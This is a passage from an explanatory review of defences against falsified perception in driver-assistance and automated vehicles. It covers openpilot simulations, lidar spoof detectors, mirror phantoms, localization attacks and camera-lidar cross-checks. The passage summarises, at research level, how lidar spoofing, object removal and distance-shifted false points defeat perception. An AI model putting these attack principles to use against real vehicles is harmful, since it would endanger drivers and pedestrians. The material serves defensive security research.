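### Adding a driver, emergency braking and a limit check

Chen and colleagues filled several of these gaps in 2025. They ran openpilot 0.9.7, then the latest stable version, in a different simulator, MetaDrive, and falsified what the software perceived instead of what it commanded. They based the attack on adversarial patches, which are printed or projected patterns that make a neural network misread a camera image. They changed the network's outputs directly instead of rendering patches, by amounts that patches had produced in earlier experiments.

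The simulations used three kinds of false perception: a wrong distance to the vehicle ahead, a wrong curvature for the path, and both together. The car travelled at 50 mph (80 km/h) on a dry highway in six scenarios. In four, the vehicle ahead kept a steady speed, accelerated, slowed down or braked suddenly to a stop. In the other two, a vehicle cut in from the next lane, or the nearer of two vehicles ahead moved out of the lane. Ten repetitions of each scenario at each of two starting distances gave 120 simulations for each kind of false perception, or 360 for each configuration of defences.

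The researchers combined three defences:

- **A simulated driver** braked or steered 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible problem, such as an unsafe gap or a lane line less than half a metre away.
- **A limit check** copied the panda's logic and blocked commands outside a fixed range, including accelerations outside the range from −3.5 to 2 m/s².
- **Automatic emergency braking** divided the distance to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed to get a time to collision, and braked when this became too short. At 50 mph, it started at about 5.9 seconds with 90 per cent of full braking. One version used the falsified distance and another had an independent sensor.

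Without any of these, every run ended in an accident. The table gives the share of accidents that each combination prevented.

| Defences in use | False distance | False curvature | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver and limit check | 45.00% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| Driver, limit check and emergency braking on falsified data | 50.83% | 47.27% | 50.00% |
| Driver, limit check and emergency braking on an independent sensor | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |
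| Emergency braking on falsified data | 19.17% | 40.00% | 25.83% |
| Emergency braking on an independent sensor | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |

Not all of the accidents were due to the false data. In 120 runs with no false data and no added defences, openpilot still had 12 accidents, ten of them when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly to a stop.

In the false-distance runs, emergency braking prevented every accident when it used an independent sensor, but only 19.17 per cent of them when it used the falsified distance. A reading that doubles the distance also doubles the computed time to collision, so the brakes come on late or not at all. Emergency braking also helped against false curvature, although it cannot steer, because openpilot was often accelerating towards the vehicle ahead and the brakes sometimes stopped the car before it left the lane.

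The limit check had much less effect. Compared with the driver alone, the driver and limit check together prevented six more accidents out of 120 when the distance was false and three fewer when the curvature was false. These differences are small enough to be chance. One would expect a small effect, because a car with a false distance estimate can hit the vehicle ahead at a steady speed without issuing a command that a limit would block. Chen and colleagues never ran the limit check without a driver, so its effect alone is unknown.

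### When defences get in each other's way

When both inputs were false, the driver alone prevented 69 per cent of accidents, more than the driver combined with any other defences. Chen and colleagues attribute this to conflicting priorities among the defences. In their simulation, the limit check had the lowest priority. Most of the remaining accidents were lane departures, which call for steering, but emergency braking overrode the driver's inputs once it activated.

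This explanation is plausible, but the table doesn't establish it, because both combinations that included the driver and emergency braking also included the limit check. The driver and the limit check by themselves prevented only 38 per cent, down from 69 per cent without the limit check. Adding emergency braking raised the figure from 38 to between 50 and 52 per cent.

Chen and colleagues do not explain that drop of 37 runs out of 120, which is too large to attribute easily to chance. Nearly all of the extra accidents were lane departures. The simulated driver steered in 32.5 per cent of runs both with and without the check, but the average mitigation time for steering was 3.16 seconds with it and 0.93 seconds without it. The check may have interfered with the recovery, or the simulation may have handled the combination badly. Finding out would require testing the limit check alone, and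 the driver with emergency braking but no limit check.

When two defences disagree, a car needs a rule for which one takes priority. UN Regulation 171 forbids driver assistance systems from suppressing the braking function of active emergency systems. It otherwise lets the manufacturer set the priorities between driver assistance and other systems, and requires the manufacturer to document them for the approval authority.

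The researchers also varied the driver's reaction time, with the other defences switched off:

| Reaction time | False distance | False curvature | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.33% | 77.50% | 70.83% |
| 2.5 s | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| 3.5 s | 41.67% | 40.00% | 53.33% |

The driver's reaction time mattered most when the steering was wrong. A driver who reacted within a second prevented over three quarters of the accidents caused by false curvature, but still failed in more than a fifth of those runs. A driver who took 2.5 seconds prevented less than half.

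A learned alternative to fixed limits performed worse than the driver in all three cases. Chen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the right accelerator and steering commands from recent driving data, and gave it sensor data that nobody had falsified. At each step $k$, the system added the difference $\delta_k$ between this prediction and openpilot's command to a running total:

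$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\ S_k + \delta_k - b).$$

The constant $b$ keeps ordinary small differences from accumulating. When the total passed a threshold, the network took over the controls. In the false-distance runs, this reduced forward collisions from 82.5 per cent of runs to 1.7 per cent, but lane departures and side collisions rose from 17.5 to 65.8 per cent. As a fallback, the network avoided the vehicle ahead but then failed to keep the car in its lane, which cancelled most of the benefit.

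All these percentages come from simulations in which the driver followed fixed rules. Chen and colleagues name both the use of simulation and the simplified driver as weaknesses. The comparison between shared and independent sensors is more reliable than the individual percentages, because the difference is very large and follows from how emergency braking works.

### What the limits take for granted

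openpilot's limits on acceleration and braking are the same whatever is around the car. Accelerating at 2 m/s² is harmless on an empty road and dangerous ten metres behind a stopped lorry. A stricter rule could forbid acceleration whenever the gap is short and closing, but it would need to know the gap, and an attacker may have falsified exactly that. A fixed limit avoids this problem because it uses no information about the surroundings. Emergency braking with its own sensor is one way to get a rule that depends on the situation without trusting the camera.

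Chen and colleagues also repeated their runs with a quarter of the normal friction, as on ice. Together, the driver, the limit check and emergency braking that relied on the falsified data prevented 18 per cent of false-curvature accidents, down from 47 per cent with normal friction. A limit that leaves enough time to recover on dry asphalt may leave too little on ice, where the tyres don't have enough grip to make the correction.

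The argument also depends on the driver watching the road. openpilot monitors the driver with a camera and gives an alert when it detects distraction, and comma.ai tells developers of modified versions not to weaken this. Under UN Regulation 171, a car travelling faster than 10 km/h must warn a driver who has looked away for 5 seconds and intensify the warning within another 3 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin bringing itself to a safe stop at most 10 seconds later, so up to 18 seconds can pass before it does. A false steering command at openpilot's limit moves the car a metre in 0.9 seconds, so driver monitoring keeps people attentive in general but can't protect a driver who is looking away when the command takes effect.

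Regulators have meanwhile allowed drivers to do less. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), a set of amendments to Regulation 171 made it possible for systems to start manoeuvres themselves and to skip "hands-on" requests. These amendments have been binding since 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). When GRVA discussed a further set in 2026, Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but objected that the wider hands-off provisions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The responsible UN committee adopted that set in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). A driver whose hands are off the wheel cannot feel it turn and has to reach for it before correcting the steering.

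Finally, the limits only work if the panda's firmware is intact. Because this firmware is separate from the driving computer, an attacker who controls only that computer still faces the limits. But somebody can replace the firmware too. comma.ai requires modified versions to keep and pass the full set of safety tests, and bans versions that break its rules from its servers. This deters careless developers more than attackers. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to take effective measures against unauthorised changes to software and hardware. The panda also cannot stop false messages that enter the car's network elsewhere, which leaves only whatever protection the carmaker built into the steering and brake controllers.

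### Without a driver

Blocking every command is no longer safe in a car with no driver, because a panda that did so on a motorway would leave nobody steering. The device would need its own fallback, such as a stored path to a safe stop, and some trustworthy sensor data to follow that path.

An automated system that performs the whole driving task would need looser limits than openpilot's, because it must be able to order hard braking and sharp swerves itself, and the limiter has to let those commands through. At openpilot's braking limit of 3.5 m/s², a car travelling at 108 km/h needs about 129 metres to stop, compared with 56 metres at 8 m/s². Regulation 171 defines a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent the collision, so openpilot's limit is too low for every such case. At Level 2, the driver or a separate emergency system can brake harder.

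UN News reports that the rules the UN forum adopted in June 2026 require such a system to do all of the driving at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules also cover vehicles without a fallback user, a person ready to take over, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. The version that would become a binding UN Regulation is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) opened a six-month objection period on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

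Looser limits also let a false command move the car more sharply. If the limiter allowed a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s² for emergency swerves, a false steering command could move the car 1 metre in about 0.6 seconds instead of 0.9. Within that time, an automatic check would have to detect the false data and the fallback would have to start correcting the car's path.

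## Checks for false objects in lidar data

A check on lidar data can use more evidence than a limit on a single command, because a solid object affects a scan in several ways. It blocks the laser, leaves a region without returns behind it and moves continuously from one scan to the next. A false object may fail to do one or more of these things. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers published four detectors based on these differences. Attacks and sensors have changed since then, and some of the detectors' assumptions no longer hold.

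### From an echo to a point

A lidar sends out a short laser pulse and times the echo. The distance to the surface is

$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the time until the echo arrives. The division by two accounts for the light travelling there and back. An echo after 200 nanoseconds puts the surface 30 metres away. The lidar knows the direction of each pulse, so it can turn the echo into a point in space. The point also shows that nothing blocked the laser on the way.

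*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a lidar chip designed to resist attacks. The basic weakness it identifies is that a receiver cannot distinguish a real echo from other laser light that arrives in the expected time window. An attacker with a laser beside the road can therefore add false points or mask real echoes. Many lidars keep only the strongest echo of each pulse, so a false point replaces the real one in the same direction.

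Lidar records fewer points from more distant objects. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 2,040 points for a car 5 to 10 metres away in KITTI, a widely used set of recordings from drives in Karlsruhe. At 20 to 25 metres, the average was 208 for a car and 62 for a pedestrian. Checks that rely on the density of points therefore work best at close range.

### Free space inside a car

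Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* that neural networks would detect a nearby "car" from far fewer points than the roughly 2,000 that a real one produces. This happened because a car partly occluded by another car also has few points, and the networks had learnt to recognise such sparse cars whether or not anything stood in front of them.

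Their detector, CARLO, adds this missing check. Its inputs are the scan and the bounding boxes, the three-dimensional boxes that the network draws around detected objects. It divides each box into cells 25 centimetres wide and works out which cells the laser passed through:

$$f = \frac{\text{cells the laser passed through}}{\text{all cells in the box}}.$$

A real car's body stops the laser at its surface, so the laser can't reach most of the box and $f$ is low. In a false car, most pulses pass between the few false points and hit the road or a wall further back, so $f$ is high. In the KITTI data, $f$ clearly separated real cars from false ones, but calculating it took about 100 milliseconds per vehicle.

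A quicker test counts points. Among all the points in the directions that the box covers, it finds the share that lie behind the box:

$$g = \frac{N_{\text{behind}}}{N_{\text{in front}} + N_{\text{inside}} + N_{\text{behind}}}.$$

CARLO's quick test takes about 5 milliseconds, but points from the road surface make it harder to tell real cars from false ones. CARLO therefore runs this test first, uses two thresholds to decide the clear cases, and sends only the doubtful ones to a slower test. The average time is 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

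Sun and colleagues placed false cars 5 to 8 metres ahead in the KITTI scans. With CARLO running, an average of 5.5 per cent of the attacks still succeeded. CARLO detected about 95 per cent of the false cars, and at least 99.5 per cent of its alarms were correct. All the real cars it wrongly flagged were at least 40 metres away. It also removed some of the networks' own errors, such as a flower bed misclassified as a car.

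Every test scene contained a false car, so the 99.5 per cent figure, which is not itself a false-alarm rate, implies roughly one false alarm per 200 scenes. At ten scans a second, that would be one every 20 seconds if the errors were independent.

### The shadow behind an object

Shadow-Catcher examines an object's shadow, the region behind it that the laser cannot reach. Hau and colleagues first confirmed that real objects have shadows. In 120 KITTI scenes, they found one behind 597 of 607 objects (98 per cent), though only 41 of 45 pedestrians. Most of the exceptions had another object directly behind them.

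Like CARLO, the system starts from the scan and the bounding boxes. For an object lower than the lidar, the length of the shadow on the ground follows from similar triangles:

$$l = d_{\text{obj}} \times \frac{h}{H - h},$$

where $d_{\text{obj}}$ is the distance to the far side of the object, $h$ is its height and $H$ is the height of the lidar. If the lidar is 1.8 metres above the road, an object 0.6 metres high whose far side is 8 metres away casts a shadow 4 metres long.

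Shadow-Catcher then looks for points in the lowest 20 centimetres of this region, where an unobstructed laser would hit the road. A real shadow may contain a few stray points, usually near its edges, so the system gives each point a weight according to its position:

$$w = 0.5^{(r_s + r_m)/\alpha}.$$

Here $r_s$ runs from 0 at the near end of the shadow to 1 at the far end, $r_m$ runs from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the side, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls. The score is the average weight $\bar{w}$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

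$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar{w} - w_0}{1 - w_0}, \qquad w_0 = 0.5^{2/\alpha}.$$

A score above 0.2 marks the shadow as abnormal.

An attacker might exploit a check that can dismiss objects by putting false points behind a real pedestrian, so that the car ignores the pedestrian. Shadow-Catcher therefore has a second stage that analyses how points cluster in the region behind an object. The region behind a false object usually contains dense groups of points from the road, while 86 per cent of real shadows contained no groups. This stage distinguished the two attacks, adding a false object and hiding a real one, with 96 per cent accuracy.

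For the main test, Hau and colleagues added a false car, pedestrian or cyclist to each of 600 scenes, again 5 to 8 metres ahead. Shadow-Catcher detected 94 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 6.9 per cent of real objects. If each scan contained four real objects and the errors were independent, about a quarter of scans would produce at least one false alarm. The boxes came from the data set's labels, so the test also left out the errors a network makes when drawing them. Checking took 3 to 6 milliseconds for a real object and 17 to 20 for a false one.

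The researchers put the system's effective range at 10 metres, assuming that an attacker could add at most 200 points. Within 10 metres, that is too few to imitate both an object and its shadow, but further away it may be enough. They accept that no defence of this kind would work against an attacker who could match the lidar's point density.

### Objects without a past

A temporal check compares a scan with earlier ones. The simplest version raises an alarm when a measured distance changes more than expected between two readings. Higgins, Jha and Wallom (2022) simulated such a test in *Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection for Sensor Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* and warned that the limit is hard to set. A real emergency or a leaf on the sensor can also change the measured distance abruptly.

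*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) applies the idea to whole objects. Its system, 3D-TC2, uses a neural network to predict an overhead map of the current scene from the previous 20 scans, with each cell labelled as vehicle, pedestrian, background or another class. The system then places the boxes detected in the current scan over this map and compares each object's class with the most common label in its box. A car that appears from nowhere is absent from the earlier scans, so its box contains mostly background.

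The test used ten 20-second scenes from nuScenes, another public set of driving recordings. 3D-TC2 took 24 milliseconds per scan and detected over 98 per cent of the false cars that had fooled an object detector. It detected only 47 to 57 per cent of the false pedestrians, depending on the object detector. With one object detector it also caught 95 per cent of false cyclists, but it would probably flag most real cyclists too, because the prediction network correctly labelled less than 10 per cent of the cells in cyclists' boxes in unaltered scans.

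*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) works with the lidar points instead of boxes. It estimates how each point moved between scans, with an added rule that points in the same cluster should move together. It uses these movements to shift the points of ten earlier scans to where they should be now, and merges them with the new scan. It then groups neighbouring points and discards every group that contains an old point. Any remaining group contains only new points, and ADoPT raises an alarm if the group has enough of them.

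Cho and colleagues also ran CARLO and 3D-TC2 on nuScenes data. The table shows their results for false objects with many points, as percentages of scans. 3D-TC2 appears twice because they paired it with two object detectors, PointPillars and SECOND.

| Detector | False cars detected | False cyclists detected | False pedestrians detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 48.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 47.2 |
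| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 98.6 | 95.0 | 56.9 | 20.7 |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 98.3 | 45.8 | 47.5 | 19.6 |
| ADoPT | 97.2 | 98.3 | 95.2 | 4.5 |

In this test CARLO did no better than chance, raising an alarm on about half of all scans whether or not they contained a false object. This doesn't disprove the original result, because CARLO's designers had fitted it to cars in KITTI, whose lidar has 64 laser beams. The nuScenes lidar has 32, so real cars have fewer points and more apparent free space. A defender would have to recalibrate such a check for each sensor and measure its false alarms again.

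ADoPT's figures have a similar weakness, because Cho and colleagues chose different settings for dense and sparse false objects. With the sparse setting, ADoPT detected 85.4 per cent of false cars and raised false alarms on 9.3 per cent of scans. Nobody can know in advance which kind of attack a car will face, so it would have to run both settings and would produce the false alarms of both.

ADoPT is also slow. It needed 2.1 seconds, in which a car at 108 km/h travels 63 metres. A faster setting took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87 per cent of the accuracy. At either setting, a car would probably brake for an obstacle a few metres ahead before the alarm came.

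The tests of both temporal systems used false objects that appeared in a single scan. Ordinary tracking software already tends to ignore these, so the tests covered the easier case. A false object that persists across scans is harder to detect because it gradually builds up a history. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting suspicious points immediately so that they never enter the history, but the system would then have to produce a result before the next scan, a tenth of a second later.

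### Vanished objects and misleading scenes

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher check the objects a detector has found, so they have nothing to check when an attack removes a real object from the data. ADoPT looks for new groups of points and would not detect missing ones. You et al. expect 3D-TC2 to detect an object's sudden disappearance, but not an object that has been hidden since the car first approached it.

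An object that an attacker has hidden from the neural network may still block the laser and leave a shadow. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) reverses the earlier method by searching the scan for empty regions and then looking for whatever caused them. This method estimated the distance to the obstacle accurately. However, it depends on the surrounding returns being intact, and an attack that scrambles a whole section of the scan also destroys the shadow's outline.

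Real scenes can also break the rules these checks rely on. Most of Shadow-Catcher's false alarms came from objects with something larger behind them, whose points fell inside the shadow. It missed false objects mainly where the region behind them was already empty because the lidar had received no returns from the road. Wet roads can produce such gaps by reflecting the laser away from the sensor. Glass causes the opposite problem. A solid structure such as a bus shelter looks partly empty because the laser passes through the glass and returns from whatever is behind it. Raindrops can add stray points anywhere. The published detection rates are averages over whole data sets, so they are a poor guide to how a check would perform in heavy rain or on a street lined with glass.

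Temporal checks have difficulty with real objects that come into view suddenly, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van. Like a false object, the child has no history in the scans, so the check may flag the child as false. If the car then ignored the child, the error could be fatal. You et al. therefore advise that the car should still avoid the collision when the check might be wrong.

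### Lidars that recognise their own pulses

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher assume that an attacker cannot place enough points precisely enough to imitate a whole car. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, disproved this by using better equipment to reproduce the complete point pattern of a nearby vehicle. The attack worked on only one of the nine lidars they measured, an older model. Manufacturers have added features to newer lidars to stop them from interfering with each other, and these features also make precise false objects much harder to produce.

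Timing randomization varies the moment at which the lidar fires each pulse. An attacker who cannot predict that moment cannot control the distance at which a false point appears. With pulse fingerprinting, the lidar sends a recognisable pattern of pulses and ignores echoes that do not match it.

Sato and colleagues recommended timing randomization for all future lidars because it made both adding false objects and removing real ones harder, at little cost. Fingerprinting worked better against removal, cutting the average success rate by 63 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for randomization. It cut the success rate for added objects by only 3 per cent, because a few false points still got through and some networks detect an object from very few points. In simulated drives, a car with fingerprinting never hit the vehicle hidden by the attack, while a car with timing randomization alone hit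 it in all ten runs when the attack started early enough.

A stronger fingerprint needs more pulses, but eye safety limits the total laser power. If the lidar divides that power among $N$ pulses, its range falls to about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its single-pulse value. Four pulses per measurement would halve the range, for example from 200 metres to 100.

These features shifted attention from adding objects to removing them. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, February 2025) reports tests on a private road with a car travelling at up to 60 km/h. An attack from the roadside made a pedestrian disappear from the detector's output at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, its braking distance at 60 km/h. Another version of the attack worked against a lidar with fingerprinting, though less reliably at close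 range. At walking pace, a vehicle running the older Autoware.AI software drove into an inflatable car that it would otherwise have stopped for.

The 2025 paper recommends newer lidars with stronger randomization and fingerprinting, along with a check on whether the sensor is working. The removal attack scatters points in a disordered pattern that rarely occurs naturally, so a measure of disorder should reveal it. As a fallback, the researchers suggest that the car slow down, as a human driver would when unable to see clearly. A second lidar may not help, because usually only one lidar covers each area around a car.

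*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the false points as statistically indistinguishable from genuine ones in the point cloud. The two papers are still compatible, because a program may be able to detect that part of a scan is scrambled without being able to identify which points in it are real. The 2026 method recovers the scene from the full waveform, the record of incoming light before the lidar reduces it to points. Most commercial lidars do not make this record available. The chip described in October 2026 works at an earlier stage, choosing random parameters for every shot so that the lidar uses only the echoes of its own laser.

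### Mirrors

Fingerprinting cannot help when the lidar's own light creates the false object. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) showed in *Seeing is Deceiving* that mirror-like surfaces can add objects to a scan or remove them, and that these effects changed Autoware's driving decisions. The lidar calculates positions as if light always travelled in a straight line, so it places a reflected object behind the mirror, where there is nothing.

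*MirrorGuard*, a defence published by Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues in November 2026, also uses occlusion. It searches each scan for large flat surfaces that might be mirrors. A mirror is opaque, so a point that appears to lie behind it cannot come from a direct echo. The light also reflects off the mirror twice, so if the mirror reflects 80 per cent of the light each time, only 64 per cent of the power remains. MirrorGuard confirms a suspected phantom over several scans, then deletes its points before any other software uses them.

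On nine real recordings of a mirror attack, MirrorGuard removed 96.3 per cent of the phantom's points and left 99.99 per cent of the other points untouched. It took an average of 59 milliseconds per scan on an ordinary processor. In simulated drives without MirrorGuard, Autoware stopped for the phantom and a following car hit the vehicle from behind. MirrorGuard prevented both. Bouferroum and colleagues limited the defence to added objects and did not test it in bad weather.

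### Lidar as a source of position

Many automated vehicles also use lidar to find their position, by matching each scan to a map or to earlier scans. False points can disturb the match without looking like a car or a pedestrian, so a check on detected objects may miss them. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reported the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot travelling a long distance. Early demonstrations depended on places with few distinctive features. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) showed that attacks can also make lidar-based localization fail in cities and indoors, where researchers had considered it robust. They note that CARLO, 3D-TC2 and ADoPT do not protect localization.

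Their defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the motion estimated from lidar with dead reckoning, which tracks the vehicle's movement from inertial sensors and wheels. It combines the disagreement in direction and in speed into one residual:

$$D = w_{\text{ori}}E_{\text{orientation}} + w_{\text{speed}}E_{\text{speed}},$$

where the weights $w$ set how much each counts. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the system discards the lidar position and relies on dead reckoning until the attack ends, then restarts the lidar localization. It detected the position errors with over 90 per cent accuracy. Laser light cannot affect the inertial sensors or wheels, but small errors in dead reckoning accumulate, so this fallback becomes less accurate the longer the attack lasts.

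## Comparing camera with lidar

Checks that use only lidar data would accept a false object whose density, shadow and history matched those of a real one. A camera image of the same place would still show an empty road. To check the lidar data against the image, software has to find something that both sensors measure.

### What both sensors observe

Each camera pixel corresponds to one direction in space, so a camera records an object's direction and outline in fine detail. Lidar records both more coarsely because it measures far fewer points. A cross-check can therefore always compare direction and outline, but it can compare distance only if the system can estimate it from the camera images.

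Two cameras mounted side by side can do this by triangulation. If a point appears at horizontal position $x_l$ in the left image and $x_r$ in the right one, the difference $d = x_l - x_r$ is its disparity, and its distance is

$$z = \frac{fb}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $b$ is the spacing between the cameras. Suppose $f$ is 700 pixels and $b$ is half a metre. A car 10 metres away then has a disparity of 35 pixels, and a car 50 metres away has one of 7 pixels. An error of one pixel changes the first distance by about 0.3 metres and the second by 6 to 8 metres. Stereo depth is precise nearby and vague far away.

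A neural network can also estimate distance from one image, using cues such as familiar size. If a car 1.8 metres wide appears 63 pixels wide to the same camera, it is 20 metres away. But cars differ in width, and if the car could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.1 metres wide, it could be anywhere from about 18 to 23 metres away. *Systematic Evaluation of Depth Backbones and Semantic Cues* (2026) notes that three-dimensional detection from a single camera is still less accurate than detection from stereo or lidar, especially at longer ranges. Jindi Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022), puts the error of a leading single-camera method at around 9 per cent and that of PSMNet, a stereo network, at less than 2 per cent. The two figures come from benchmarks that measure error differently, so they are only roughly comparable.

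### From a lidar point to an alarm

Comparing the two sensors starts with calibration, which gives the rotation $R$ and shift $t$ between the lidar and the camera, along with the camera's focal length and image centre $(c_x, c_y)$. Any calibration error will later look like a disagreement between the sensors. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a misalignment of half a degree moves every lidar point by about six pixels in the image, or 44 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres.

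The software then pairs each scan with an image from the same moment. At ten frames a second, a scan paired with the neighbouring image instead is a tenth of a second off, and a car crossing at 54 km/h moves 1.5 metres in that time.

Next comes projection. The software converts a lidar point $p$ to the camera's coordinates, $(x, y, z) = Rp + t$, with $x$ to the right, $y$ downwards and $z$ forwards. It then calculates the pixel on which the point falls:

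$$u = f\frac{x}{z} + c_x, \qquad v = f\frac{y}{z} + c_y.$$

After projection, the software can match whole objects or single pixels. To match objects, it compares the boxes one network draws in the image with the projections of boxes another network draws around lidar points. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. To match pixels, it compares the lidar distance with the distance estimated from the camera image at each pixel where a lidar point falls.

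The residual is then the number of unmatched objects, or the share of pixels at which the distances differ too much. The last step is to set a threshold for it from recordings of ordinary driving. The threshold has to allow for errors in calibration, timing and depth estimation, and for some real differences in what the sensors record. A lidar on the roof has a slightly different view from a camera behind the windscreen, so one may record a surface that is hidden from the other.

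An early system called LIFE combined several of these comparisons. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes LIFE as matching objects in the forward view, comparing points in the image with raw lidar data, and using learned predictions to test whether each sensor's data looked as expected.

### Using distance as common ground

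Zhang's framework compares distances pixel by pixel, using one lidar and two cameras. One camera serves as the reference. PSMNet uses both camera images to compute a disparity for every pixel of the reference image. The framework also projects the lidar points into that image and converts their distances to disparities, so that both sets of values use the same units. It compares only pixels that have a lidar value.

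If $D_L$ is the disparity from lidar and $D_C$ the one from the cameras, a pixel counts as inconsistent when both of these conditions hold:

$$|D_L - D_C| > 3 \text{ pixels}, \qquad \frac{|D_L - D_C|}{\min(D_L, D_C)} > 0.05.$$

The residual $E$ is the fraction of compared pixels that are inconsistent, and the system raises an alarm when $E$ exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, a designer collects values of $E$ from normal driving and chooses what share of them may exceed it.

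With the example camera above, the comparison tests nearby distances well but barely tests distant ones. If the cameras place a surface at 10 metres, the pixel counts as inconsistent when the lidar distance is below 9.2 or above 10.9 metres. At 50 metres, the lidar distance can be 15 metres too short before the pixel counts as inconsistent.

Zhang tested the system on 1,000 sets of KITTI data, with falsified data from each sensor alone and from every combination of sensors. The false lidar data contained an obstacle as wide as a lane less than 10 metres ahead, and the false images contained a large bright spot. An unprotected lidar-based detector accepted the false obstacle in 986 of 1,000 cases. An unprotected camera-based detector's average precision for cars, a score that rewards finding the real objects and penalises false detections, fell from 84.6 to 61.5 per cent.

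The table gives the average share of falsifications detected by the framework and by Zhang's baseline, a simpler comparison of detected objects. The second column covers a variant that replaces the lidar with a third camera.

| Comparison | One lidar, two cameras | Three cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Distances, no normal recording above the threshold | 99.46% | 99.94% |
| Distances, 1% of normal recordings above it | 99.89% | 99.97% |
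| Distances, 5% of normal recordings above it | 99.91% | 100% |
| Objects, 50% overlap required | 65.32% | 67.17% |
| Objects, 70% overlap required | 59.54% | 63.39% |

Zhang explains that comparing objects tends to fail when the false data covers an important object only partly or not at all. Comparing distances detects these disturbances, including some that might not have changed how the car drove.

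The false-alarm rates in the table are settings, and the rate on new roads could be higher. Even zero false alarms in 1,000 recordings would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, which at ten independent checks a second means a false alarm every 33 seconds on average. The margin between normal and falsified cases is also modest. With one lidar and two cameras, $E$ was below 20 per cent in most normal cases and above 25 per cent in most falsified ones. Rain or a slight shift in calibration might close that gap.

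$E$ is an average over the whole view, so it also responds weakly to small objects, such as a distant pedestrian who accounts for only a few dozen of many thousands of lidar points. Calculating $E$ separately for each part of the image would make the check more sensitive to such objects, but would probably cause more false alarms.

Since a single comparison cannot show which sensor is false, Zhang's framework runs several with different members. With one lidar and three cameras, the pattern of alarms identifies a single false sensor:

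| False sensor | Lidar, camera 1, reference | Lidar, camera 2, reference | Camera 1, camera 2, reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Lidar | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Camera 1 | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Camera 2 | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Reference camera | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

The car could then ignore that sensor and continue with the others. Zhang proves that the method works for one lidar and $n \geq 3$ cameras, as long as no more than $n - 2$ sensors give false data. The proof assumes that a comparison raises an alarm whenever any sensor in it gives false data. The experiments supported this assumption for false data that did not match across sensors.

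### Agreement in the image, disagreement in space

Many perception programs use a single camera in each direction, so they have no stereo distance to compare with the lidar's. Hallyburton, Miroslav Pajic and their colleagues at Duke University and the University of Michigan tested lidar spoofing on five such programs, which fuse lidar with camera images, and on three that use lidar alone. The attacker in their study could add false lidar points but could not affect the camera or the car's computers.

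Fusion gave good protection when the false lidar points had no relation to the camera image. Such attacks succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time against most of the fusion programs tested. The exception, EPNET, was already unreliable, since nearly 40 per cent of its detections on unaltered data were false.

The protection failed when the false points lay in the same direction as a real vehicle but at a different distance, leaving all eight programs vulnerable. This happens because multiplying $x$, $y$ and $z by the same number in the projection formulas leaves $u$ and $v$ unchanged, so every point along a line from the camera falls on the same pixel. A camera image of a car 20 metres away can therefore match lidar points 30 metres away in direction and outline. A single camera constrains direction far better than distance.

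In such a case, the software may place the real car several metres from its true position. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Pajic warned that this could make adaptive cruise control respond as if the vehicle ahead were braking or speeding up.

Hallyburton and colleagues found that nearly 100 per cent of vehicles 15 to 60 metres away were "attackable" in almost every program. A vehicle counted as attackable if at least one of the many arrangements they simulated succeeded for it, so the figure is the share of vehicles exposed to attack, not the success rate of a single attempt. Their physical tests showed that false points could appear at a controlled distance behind a real car, but did not fully cover the case where the spoofing equipment and the target car were both moving. Sato and colleagues later found that features of newer lidars make it much harder to place false points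 precisely.

None of the existing defences in the Duke study solved the problem. The researchers ran three of them, including the lidar-only checks CARLO and Shadow-Catcher, but assessed LIFE by reasoning alone, without running it. LIFE's designers had tested it with stereo images, so its response to a false distance is still unknown.

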